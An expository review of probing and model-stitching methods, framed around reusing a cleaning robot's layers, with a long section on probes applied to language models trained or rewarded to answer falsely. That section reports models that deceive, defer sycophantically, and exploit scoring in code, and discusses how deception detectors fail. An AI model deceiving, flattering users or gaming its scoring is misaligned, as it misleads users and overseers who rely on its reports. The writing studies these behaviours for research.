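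Their measurements show why this doesn't settle the practical question. They compared multilingual BERT, a language model, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. In Turkish, BERT appeared to hold less information about the tags than fastText, by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. That is impossible in theory if BERT's vectors identify the word, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from limited data. A company with a few thousand labelled photographs faces the same difficulty. It needs to know how much work remains after the robot's layers have run, which Pimentel and colleagues call ease of extraction and recommend as the better target.

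Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by splitting a probe's loss into three terms:

loss = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The last term measures how far the probe's predictions *q* are from the best possible predictions *p*. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well. I think this part of the reply succeeds.

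There is weaker support for their further claim that control tasks and the baseline used by Pimentel and colleagues are nearly equivalent. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation, which is false when each word always gets the same label and the word can be identified from the representation.

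Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so a lookup table with no learned weights solves the task about as well as anything can. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. This objection matters less for reuse, because the labels that a dirt probe has memorised came from the company's own labellers and shouldn't count as something the probe extracted from the robot.

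A more damaging problem is that accuracy on random labels depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) trained probes on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe's accuracy on random labels was 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the copy, and a multilayer probe's was 69.6% and 45.7%. The paper also tested a trained prefix, a set of artificial input vectors that gets the model itself to output the label. The prefix's accuracy on random labels was 74.5% with the trained model and 7.7% with the copy.

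The prefix had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model. But on the random copy it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, so it could do very little without GPT-2's trained weights. A careful programmer would therefore test the dirt probe both with random labels and on a randomly initialised robot.

### Measuring the probe's work in bits

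*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that includes the effort needed to achieve it. In its setup, Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.15 bits at 90%. Bob also needs the probe to decode the labels, so the total must include the bits needed to describe the probe.

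In the *online code*, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, using about 5.5 bits per label when there are 45 possible tags. She and Bob train identical probes on those labels, and she uses hers to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. A probe that learns from few examples saves bits early, so the total number of bits is small when the representation already encodes the labels in a simple way.

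On ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode and the random tags took 515. On the word vectors below it, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. A second version of the method sends the probe's weights explicitly and prunes units that take more bits to send than they save. On ELMo's first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

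ELMo's first layer ranks above its second by description length (96 kilobits against 115) but below it by selectivity. The measures disagree because description length is short whenever the tags are easy to obtain, even if the probe gets them partly by recognising words, whereas selectivity penalises a layer that makes words easy to recognise. Description length is more useful for someone who wants a working estimator from a small labelled dataset. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing accuracy against the probe's complexity, since researchers can easily game either one alone.

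### Controls in recent work

Researchers still use control tasks on large language models, but often in a looser form. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, and leaves out the rule that every occurrence of a word gets the same label. Without a rule of this kind, nothing the probe memorises can help it on new examples. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) used plain random labels on time series forecasting models. Accuracy on the control stayed near chance throughout, so selectivity followed raw accuracy and added no information. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question about an image a fixed random answer, which has the same weakness if the test questions are new to the probe.

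Controls work better when researchers first ask what shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched into the model. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for the Llama model and 0.263 for the Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

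A control can also prevent a false discovery. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), multilayer probes seemed to read an object's colour from six language models. For one Llama model, the correct answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, but the control probe scored 88.2%. The task had only about eight colours, so the probe could have scored that well without any information about the particular object.

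*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measured selectivity as Pythia language models trained and found that control scores hardly moved. For two grammatical properties, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint but rose steadily. Rising selectivity suggests that the model is making a property easier to read, even when the control results don't justify crediting the model with the full estimate.

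### Present in the network, or used by it

A selective probe shows that information is easy to read, but the network may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by deleting information from BERT and checking whether it still predicted words correctly. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used from the representation, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. They also restored the property's correct labels and retrained the final step to see whether losing that property explained any drop in accuracy.

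Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the most common label, but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

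These deletions were crude. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random directions was nearly as harmful. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test with methods that remove about one direction per label. With one of these methods, deleting grammatical relations reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 86.8%, while deleting random directions reduced it to 93.7%. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but far less than the drop to 7.1% in the original test suggested.

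Deleting too little can also mislead. Many researchers remove only the direction their probe found, but a network can store the same quantity twice. If the robot keeps its dirt estimate in two places and the probe reads one of them, deleting that copy disables the probe while the robot can go on using the other. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that a newly trained probe recovered its original accuracy after such deletions in every case checked. Removing every linearly readable copy lowered two pretrained models' accuracy on the task by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while random deletions of the same size lowered it by under 3%. The probe also worked best several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage, so an estimate may be easiest to read somewhere other than where the network relies on it.

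Even carefully deleting a property from one layer can't show that a network never used it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and when they hid the words to be predicted, deleting those boundaries from the middle layers reduced accuracy. Their method also doesn't remove information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe still identified tense in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. A probe on a network trained on an equal number of ordinary examples reached 82.9%. No word associated with a tense appeared in both the probe's training and test data, so memorised words can't explain the result.

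Much of the information came from word vectors already trained for another purpose. On the full dataset, starting from random word vectors instead cut the accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. But networks can also pick up useless information on their own. Ravichander and colleagues trained one to detect whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. A probe predicted whether a string contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information but did the main task equally well.

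The cleaning robot may therefore register dirt on shelves even though it was never rewarded for doing so, especially if its network's first layers came from a general image model.

### Unused information and the objective

Information that the robot doesn't use is less likely to be biased towards its goal. Training changes a feature directly only to the extent that the feature affects the output. Training can reinforce an exaggerated estimate of kitchen dirt if the exaggeration makes the robot collect more reward, but it can't directly reinforce an exaggerated shelf-dirt signal that no later layer reads. Unused features can still be distorted, because they share weights with used ones and the robot's goal affects which rooms it sees.

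For the same reason, nothing in training pushes an unused signal to be accurate. The robot may pass along colours and textures without ever estimating how dirty a shelf is, and a probe can then compute the dirtiness from them. The tense experiment is consistent with this, since much of what the probe read was already in the word vectors. A successful probe for an unused property is therefore weak evidence that the network contains a computation someone could cut out. The network is more likely to compute a property it uses, but the objective has had more opportunity to shape that computation. This trade-off is an inference from how training works, since none of these experiments measured slant.

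Control tasks test how much a probe contributes to an estimate, but they do not test for goals. Suppose two dirt probes each judge 2,000 photographs and make 100 mistakes. The first makes its mistakes evenly across rooms, and calls clean rooms dirty as often as it calls dirty rooms clean. The second makes all of its mistakes by calling clean kitchens dirty. If both score 65% on random labels, both have an accuracy of 95% and a selectivity of 30 percentage points, although only the second is biased towards calling kitchens dirty.

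A probe meant to detect dirt could even be detecting the robot's expected reward instead. If most of the dirty rooms in the labelled photographs are kitchens, the two quantities are correlated, and a linear probe could predict the labels from expected reward with high selectivity. Deleting the signal would disrupt the robot's behaviour, so the probe would also pass the test for use. To detect the mistake, the programmers need cases where the amount of dirt doesn't match the expected reward, such as dirty attics and clean kitchens. Researchers have created similar cases in language models by training the models to answer falsely and then probing them for the truth.

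## Probes on models trained to answer falsely

When researchers train a language model to deny that Paris is in France, they change which answers are rewarded but not the facts. If a probe reads an estimate of the truth that doesn't depend on the model's goals, its output should stay the same after this training. A shift towards the false answers would mean that the estimate depends partly on the training objective.

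Training can also make a model's answers less truthful without anyone intending it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared two Llama models before and after training for user satisfaction. The share of answers that made a positive claim rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the facts were negative, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the facts were unknown. These figures cover only what the models wrote, and their representations may have changed much less.

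### Right for Alice, wrong for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used 12 datasets and 96 fine-tuned models. The researchers trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They then trained probes on Alice prompts, where the models' answers were true, and tested them on Bob prompts, where the answers were often false.

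Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. The best method was a linear probe that compares the model's representations of a question paired with each of its two possible answers. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. If a model's own answers score 0.95 on Alice's prompts and 0.15 on Bob's, a probe that recovers 89% of the gap scores about 0.86 on Bob's prompts, even though the model's answers there are mostly wrong.

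The share fell to 75% when the test questions were harder than the ones used to train the probe. This figure is more useful for extracting knowledge that people can't easily check, because the labelled examples will usually be the easier questions.

The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers they sometimes matched the model's false output, which makes sense because the last layers have to prepare the answer. Someone who wants the robot's dirt detector should probably also look in the middle of its network, before the layers that choose a direction to drive.

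Each model still had to answer Alice correctly, so training kept rewarding whatever computes the truth, which makes the probe's task easier. The cleaning robot was never rewarded for detecting dirt on shelves, and the quirky-model result gives no reason to think a probe would find an estimate of it. Although the experiment is a good test for slant, it is therefore a poor test for omission, where the model may never have computed the information.

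*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that standard fine-tuning shapes a model's actions and not its beliefs, and that models trained to lie may have learned only a simple reflex. If a model still works out the right answer and then reverses it in its late layers, a probe on the middle layers will find the right answer. A network trained from the start on an objective that favours false answers might be different.

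### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

Probes trained only on truthful answers have a weakness that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, *t* for whether a statement is true and *a* for whether the model is going to endorse it, each either +1 or −1. A probe computes the score

*s* = 0.3*t* + 0.7*a*.

On Alice's prompts, *a* = *t*, so *s* = *t* and the probe is perfect. On prompts where the model always gives the false answer, *a* = −*t*, so *s* = −0.4*t* and the probe is wrong every time. Its AUROC drops from 1 to 0, although the layer contains the truth in both cases. With the two weights swapped, *s* would be 0.4*t* and the AUROC would stay at 1. We can't tell from truthful examples which pair of weights is right, because both fit them perfectly.

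*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found this pattern in language models that had to report a secret bit using a code the researchers randomised. At the final layer, probes fitted only on contexts where the model complied scored near zero when it deceived. Probes fitted on both compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned through reward to answer falsely and gave false answers in every deceptive trial the researchers evaluated.

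Deception learned from reward initially seemed to affect the probes differently from deception on instruction, but the difference did not recur in matched pairs of models from other families. The paper's claim covers only whether a probe can decode the truth, not whether the model believes or uses it.

A company could therefore mistake errors caused by a probe's badly chosen training set for evidence of a goal in the network. If a dirt probe fails on clean kitchens, the programmers should first refit it on examples that include clean kitchens and dirty attics. Bias in the robot's own estimate is a serious possibility only if the errors remain.

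A stricter test is to fit the probe before the model's incentives change and then keep it fixed. A frozen probe succeeds only if the old direction in the representation still works, whereas refitting can find the truth after it has moved to a new direction. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) applied a frozen probe to models whose answers had collapsed to a single verdict during reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect the truth. The paper also cites a study in which fine-tuning damaged a model's ability to express "I don't know". Probes fitted on the original model still separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model.

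It also cites a less encouraging result from models trained with reinforcement learning on code. After that training, a probe refitted for code could separate code that exploited the scoring from code that did not, but refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. So probes can still recover information about a particular task after a model's incentives change, even when a general-purpose lie detector fails.

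### Searching for the truth without labels

All these probes need people to label true and false statements, which is hard when a model has information that people lack. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed finding the truth without labels, from its logical structure. Only one answer to a yes-or-no question is correct, so the probabilities of the two answers should add up to 1. They argued that few other features of a network would satisfy this condition.

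Their method is called contrast-consistent search (CCS). For each question, it builds one text that ends in "Yes", *x*⁺, and one that ends in "No", *x*⁻. It takes the model's representation of each and subtracts the average for all the texts with the same ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". A linear probe then assigns each text a probability *p* of being true, and training minimises the sum of two losses:

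consistency = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the losses are 0.01 and 0.04. Without the second loss, a probe could be perfectly consistent by answering 0.5 to everything. Even a perfectly trained probe only sorts the questions into two groups, and something else has to determine which group is "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

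Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the result to hope for from an estimate that doesn't depend on the model's goals, but it comes from a single model that was given a misleading prompt rather than trained to answer falsely.

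Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the consistency condition without tracking truth. Questions can be sorted into two groups by any feature, such as whether they contain an even number of letters. If *h* is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, a probe can output *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. Its consistency loss is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]², which is 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0, so a probe that only tracks whether the number of letters is even achieves the best possible loss.

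A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing both of a probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value, on any chosen set of questions, does not change a corrected, symmetrical version of the loss. For every possible set of answers, there is therefore a probe with the same loss. Neither theorem shows that training will find these probes, or that a linear probe can express them. Which probe training finds depends on which features are prominent in the representation.

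Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes instead predicted the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

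In a third experiment, example answers showed that Alice was right about every topic except companies, which she always misclassified because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, but almost half of them gave her answers on companies and the right answers on everything else. The two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers here, so an implied opinion is less distracting than a stated one.

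Farquhar and colleagues admit that these probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. In the film experiment, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, though it would still have failed to find the truth. They also worry, more broadly, that adding further logical conditions won't help, because a capable model also represents what other people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

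The danger for reuse is that the source network's objective may help determine which feature is most prominent. In a robot trained on dirt rewards, a search without labels could easily find expected reward. Training a probe with labels is safer, and it worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

### New topics, instructions and roles

An estimator also has to work on material its makers did not label. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models, on statements ranging from "The city of Paris is in France" to sums with three operations. In the main model, which has 32 layers, probes trained on simple statements about cities were nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC was about 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia",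 because they had learned a feature that reverses with the word "not". By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that failures with negation depend more on the model than on the probe. According to the layer-by-layer result, whether a probe fails with negation can also change between layers of a single model.

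Probes failed on harder statements, and choosing a better layer did not fix this. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on similar claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the truth was still readable, but in a different direction. The direction also changed when the prompt asked the model whether a factual statement was correct, becoming almost perpendicular to the one that probes found without the question.

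Roles in a conversation can reverse a probe's ratings. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to separate factual from non-factual answers. After a short exchange announcing that it was "opposite day", the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. They suggest the probe may have been detecting which answer the situation called for, since training normally rewards the factual one.

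They then added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data, which should have fixed this confusion. The new probe still reversed after role-play conversations, but only on questions about the conversation's topic. Questions about basic science were mostly unaffected. In one conversation, the model played a character who explained the power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. In a scripted argument between two copies of the model about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, which suggests that the role matters more than the content.

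These conversations show that a probe can pass one test with reversed answers and fail another. They are not evidence that an objective changed the model's knowledge, because no training took place during them. It would be safer for the inspector to give the extracted detector the same kind of input every time, with no task or conversation attached.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked more directly at incentives. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the other four. But the probes mostly failed on sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. If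 the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that answer as a lie.

The failure was worse after the post-training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Developers reward answers that people like during post-training, so incentives may have changed how the networks represent truth. But post-training also changes many other things, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. Some of the sycophantic answers may also not be lies, because a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics could be treating the user's opinion as evidence.

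A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence for a general truth direction. But one dataset makes that probe unsuitable as a plain estimator. The prompts in that dataset tell the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the labels count *true* statements as lies because they violate what the user expects. A probe that gets those cases right is detecting honesty relative to an expectation. An inspector needs a signal that shows whether the floor is dirty, regardless of what anyone expected to hear.

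### Believing and wanting

If a probe on the robot responds to dirty kitchens, the robot may be representing that the kitchen is dirty or that it should go there. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers who study the inside of AI systems need to distinguish the two. For example, a system that represents members of some group as often being denied loans is very different from one whose goal is that they be denied loans, though the same concepts are active in both. Chalmers calls belief and desire *propositional attitudes*, meaning different stances towards the same claim, and allows that even a thermostat has simple versions of them in its temperature reading and its target temperature.

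Chalmers thinks probes are suited to belief-like states, but he sees no obvious way to extend them to goals without independent information about what the system's goals are.

He also distinguishes the information a state carries from how the system uses it, and truth probes mostly measure the information. Ying and colleagues pushed a model's activity along truth directions. Directions specific to one kind of statement mostly made the model slightly better at preferring correct answers to wrong ones, while the general direction made it slightly worse. So the signal that probes can read across the most kinds of statement may not be one the model uses to answer.

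A probe trained to predict reward may detect the model's confidence instead. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict a model's expected reward that needed fewer than 1% of the units in a layer. Switching off the top 1% in one early layer cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%, while switching off random units had little effect. But the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so expected reward equalled the chance of being right, and the units could equally well encode the model's confidence. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to reward some wrong answers.

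The experiments on quirky models come closest to separating belief from desire. Probes on the models' middle layers mostly kept tracking the facts when training rewarded a different answer, so they were probably not detecting what the model was trying to produce. This is evidence only about belief, since nobody located a corresponding representation of the goal.

A fuller test would both read the signal and change it. It would show the same dirty kitchen to two robots, one rewarded for encountering dirt and one penalised for it. A signal for dirt should be high in both robots, whereas a signal for expected reward should be high only in the first. The test would then raise the signal artificially while the robots face a clean kitchen. If the signal represents dirt, the first robot should drive in and the second should stay away. If it represents expected reward, both should drive in.

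## Stitching one network's layers into another

A probe reads one quantity from a network. Stitching is closer to what the inspector's makers want to do, because it places the robot's lower layers, unchanged, beneath the inspector's upper layers. If the inspector works as well as before, the robot's layers are a working replacement for its own. Researchers first used stitching to test whether networks with different training learn similar things, and early results suggested that they do. Later experiments showed that a stitched network can do well even when its two halves have almost nothing in common.

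### The stitching layer and the penalty

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, give the standard definition. Let *r* be the source's lower layers, which turn an input into a representation, and let *A* be the host. Cut *A* at some layer and call everything above the cut *u*. A small stitching layer *s* goes between *r* and *u*. Researchers train *s* on the host's task and keep all the other weights frozen. The penalty is the lowest loss they can reach this way, minus the loss of the intact host:

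penalty = min over *s* of *L*(*u* ∘ *s* ∘ *r*) − *L*(*A*)

For classifiers, the loss *L* is usually the share of wrong answers. If the intact inspector misjudges 10% of photographs and the best stitched version misjudges 12%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. The penalty is negative if stitching improves the network, as it did when Bansal and colleagues replaced the lower layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of one trained on 25,000.

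The stitching layer is necessary because networks store the same quantities in different places. Two networks that differ only in the order of their units compute the same thing, but plugging layers from one directly into the other would fail. Like a probe, *s* has to be weak, because a strong one could learn to detect dirt by itself. For image networks, *s* is normally a linear function that mixes the numbers at one position in the image, using the same weights at every position, so it can't combine information from different parts of the image.

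As with probes, an untrained network serves as a control. If it stitches well as a source, *s* or the host is responsible for the result. Bansal and colleagues found that the penalty was high when the host received a deep layer of a random network, but low when it received one of the first few layers. Random early layers probably preserve enough of the image for the rest of the host to use. A low penalty near the input is therefore weak evidence about what a source learned. Retraining all the upper layers, instead of only *s*, is even less informative, because the result can be good whether the source is trained or random.

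### Sources with other training objectives

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, who introduced stitching in 2015, found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places also worked in AlexNet, a network trained to recognise objects. Bansal and colleagues then compared networks trained with different kinds of objectives. Their host was a supervised network, trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. Their sources were three self-supervised networks, trained on the same photographs without labels, each with only a simple linear classifier trained on top. All four networks were ResNet-50s, a common design for image networks.

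The self-supervised layers worked in the supervised network wherever the researchers made the cut, and the error rate rose by at most 5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the increase for one self-supervised method was at most 3 points. Stitching together two supervised networks with different random starting weights raised the error rate by amounts in the same range.

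A standard similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), gave much less clear results for the same CIFAR-10 networks. CKA is 1 if images with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer.

The two measures can disagree because CKA depends on the whole representation, while stitching depends only on the parts the host uses. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 random numbers to a representation. CKA would fall, but the penalty would not change, since *s* can discard the extra numbers. They count this as an advantage of stitching, but it is also a limitation for someone worried about goals, because the penalty does not measure what else the source's layers contain, such as an estimate of expected reward. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation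 Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) proves an upper limit on the penalty that depends on how well two representations align, so close alignment guarantees a low penalty, but not the reverse.

Another of the 2021 experiments is closer to the case of the robot and the inspector, because the source's task required less information than the host's. Bansal and colleagues trained a source network on CIFAR-10 just to distinguish animals from objects, then stitched its layers into a host that named all ten classes. The first half of the source's layers worked as well as the host's own, but later layers did not. The same was true of sources trained with random labels on 10% or 50% of the images, while a source trained entirely on random labels failed at earlier layers.

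This looks like omission. A network that only has to output "animal" can discard the difference between a cat and a dog, and it seems to do so late in its processing. The inspector's makers might avoid the problem by taking only the robot's early layers, but those mostly detect things like edges and textures, which any image network would provide. Layers closer to a finished dirt estimate are more useful to take, but the robot's objective has probably shaped them more.

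### Joins between layers that should not match

Bansal and colleagues joined corresponding layers, such as the fifth layer of one network to the sixth of another. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small networks with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10. For all 256 ordered pairs, they stitched every block of layers in the source network into every block in the host. They expected each source layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours.

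A source layer could replace almost any host layer at an earlier relative depth. For example, a layer three quarters of the way up the source could replace one a quarter of the way up the host, and the host then repeated much of the source's processing. Untrained networks mostly had low accuracy in the same tests, so the strength of the stitching layers alone did not explain the result.

Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Deep layers may keep more detail about the image than people assume, or *s* may only have to pass on the class, which is easy to read from deep layers. Alternatively, *s* may be "hacking" the host, producing activity that the host would never produce on its own but that its upper layers happen to classify correctly. To test for hacking, they measured how far the stitched activity was from the host's normal activity, and compared the result with that of a stitching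 layer trained to imitate the normal activity. The differences were mostly in the direction they predicted, but too small to settle the question.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found much stronger evidence for hacking. They cut a network in two and stitched it back together, using each of its own layers in turn as the source. The best replacement for a layer should be that same layer, since *s* can then leave everything unchanged. When they trained *s* on the classification task, the same layer was the best replacement for only 64% of layers in ResNets and 24% in vision transformers, another kind of image network.

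They then trained detectors to tell each layer's ordinary activity from its activity on unrelated images, and applied them to the stitched networks. In most cases the detectors separated stitched activity from ordinary activity almost perfectly. This happened even in some cases where they stitched a layer to itself and *s* initially changed nothing. Training had moved *s* away from a perfect match, apparently because unusual activity got slightly better scores.

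So even when an inspector has a low stitching penalty, its upper layers may be receiving patterns of activity they never received in training. Its score is accurate for the test photographs, but it is hard to predict how those layers will respond to kitchens that differ from those in the test.

One repair is direct matching, which trains *s* to reproduce the host's own activity at the cut. If *h* is the host's lower layers, *s* is trained without labels to minimise the average distance between *s*(*r*(*x*)) and *h*(*x*) over a set of inputs *x*. With this method, every layer was its own best replacement, and whenever the stitched network did well, its activity looked ordinary. The method was worse at finding corresponding layers in two separately trained networks, where it picked the right one for 66% of ResNet layers and 12% of transformer layers. It can also be too strict, because it penalises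 differences that don't affect the host's later layers.

### Joins between networks that use different information

Even a stitching layer that produces normal activity could be passing on the wrong information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built a test in which they knew what each network relied on. They used pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to name the digit from pictures with random background colours, so only shape was useful. Another learned to name the colour from pictures with random digits. Both scored over 98% on a third set, in which each digit always had its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1.

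The researchers used this third set to stitch the colour network's lower layers into the digit network. The stitched network was more accurate than the intact digit network, wherever they made the cut. Someone who looked only at the penalty would conclude that the two networks had learned the same thing.

The colour network may have let some information about shape through, so Smith and colleagues trained a source on plain patches of colour, and also used plain patches to train and test *s*. The host recognised grey digits with 99.0% accuracy. The stitched network sorted the patches into ten classes with 100% accuracy at every cut, although none of the images contained a digit.

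They then replaced the source with ten random vectors, one per class. They added noise to each vector to get thousands of examples and fed these to a digit network through *s*. This also worked. Results varied more with larger networks, as the table shows. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which surface texture no longer indicates the class, so networks have to rely on shape.

| Source and host | Accuracy, cut before block 1 (%) | Cut before block 3 (%) | Cut before the final classifier (%) | Intact host (%) |
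|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized ImageNet | 58.4 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet into ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| Ten ImageNet classes into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |

The birdsong network had learned to identify ten species from images of the sound frequencies in their songs. Its final classifier also sorted ten kinds of ImageNet photographs with 88.4% accuracy, once *s* had learned which species should represent each kind.

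The likely reason is that good classifiers gather each class into a tight cluster. Let *c*₁ to *c*₁₀ be the centres of ten clusters in the source, and *t*₁ to *t*₁₀ the positions of the host's ten classes. If the centres are linearly independent, as almost any ten vectors with at least ten entries are, there is a matrix *M* such that *Mcᵢ* = *tᵢ* for every *i*. The targets can be any vectors, so *c*₃ and *t*₃ need not be related. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues added enough noise to make the clusters overlap.

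Comparing against an untrained network doesn't rule this out. A deep layer with random weights doesn't separate the classes well, so the control checks that *s* can't create clusters, but not whether it can relabel existing ones. Smith and colleagues showed relabelling directly. They cut a digit network, joined it back to itself and shifted all the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitched network learned the shifted labels without losing accuracy, especially at the later cuts.

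Most of these experiments depart from the original method by training *s* on a different task from the host's, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary uses of stitching. But the first experiment with coloured digits follows the original method, and the penalty failed there too. We therefore can't use the low penalty for the self-supervised and supervised networks of 2021 to determine whether they learned different things.

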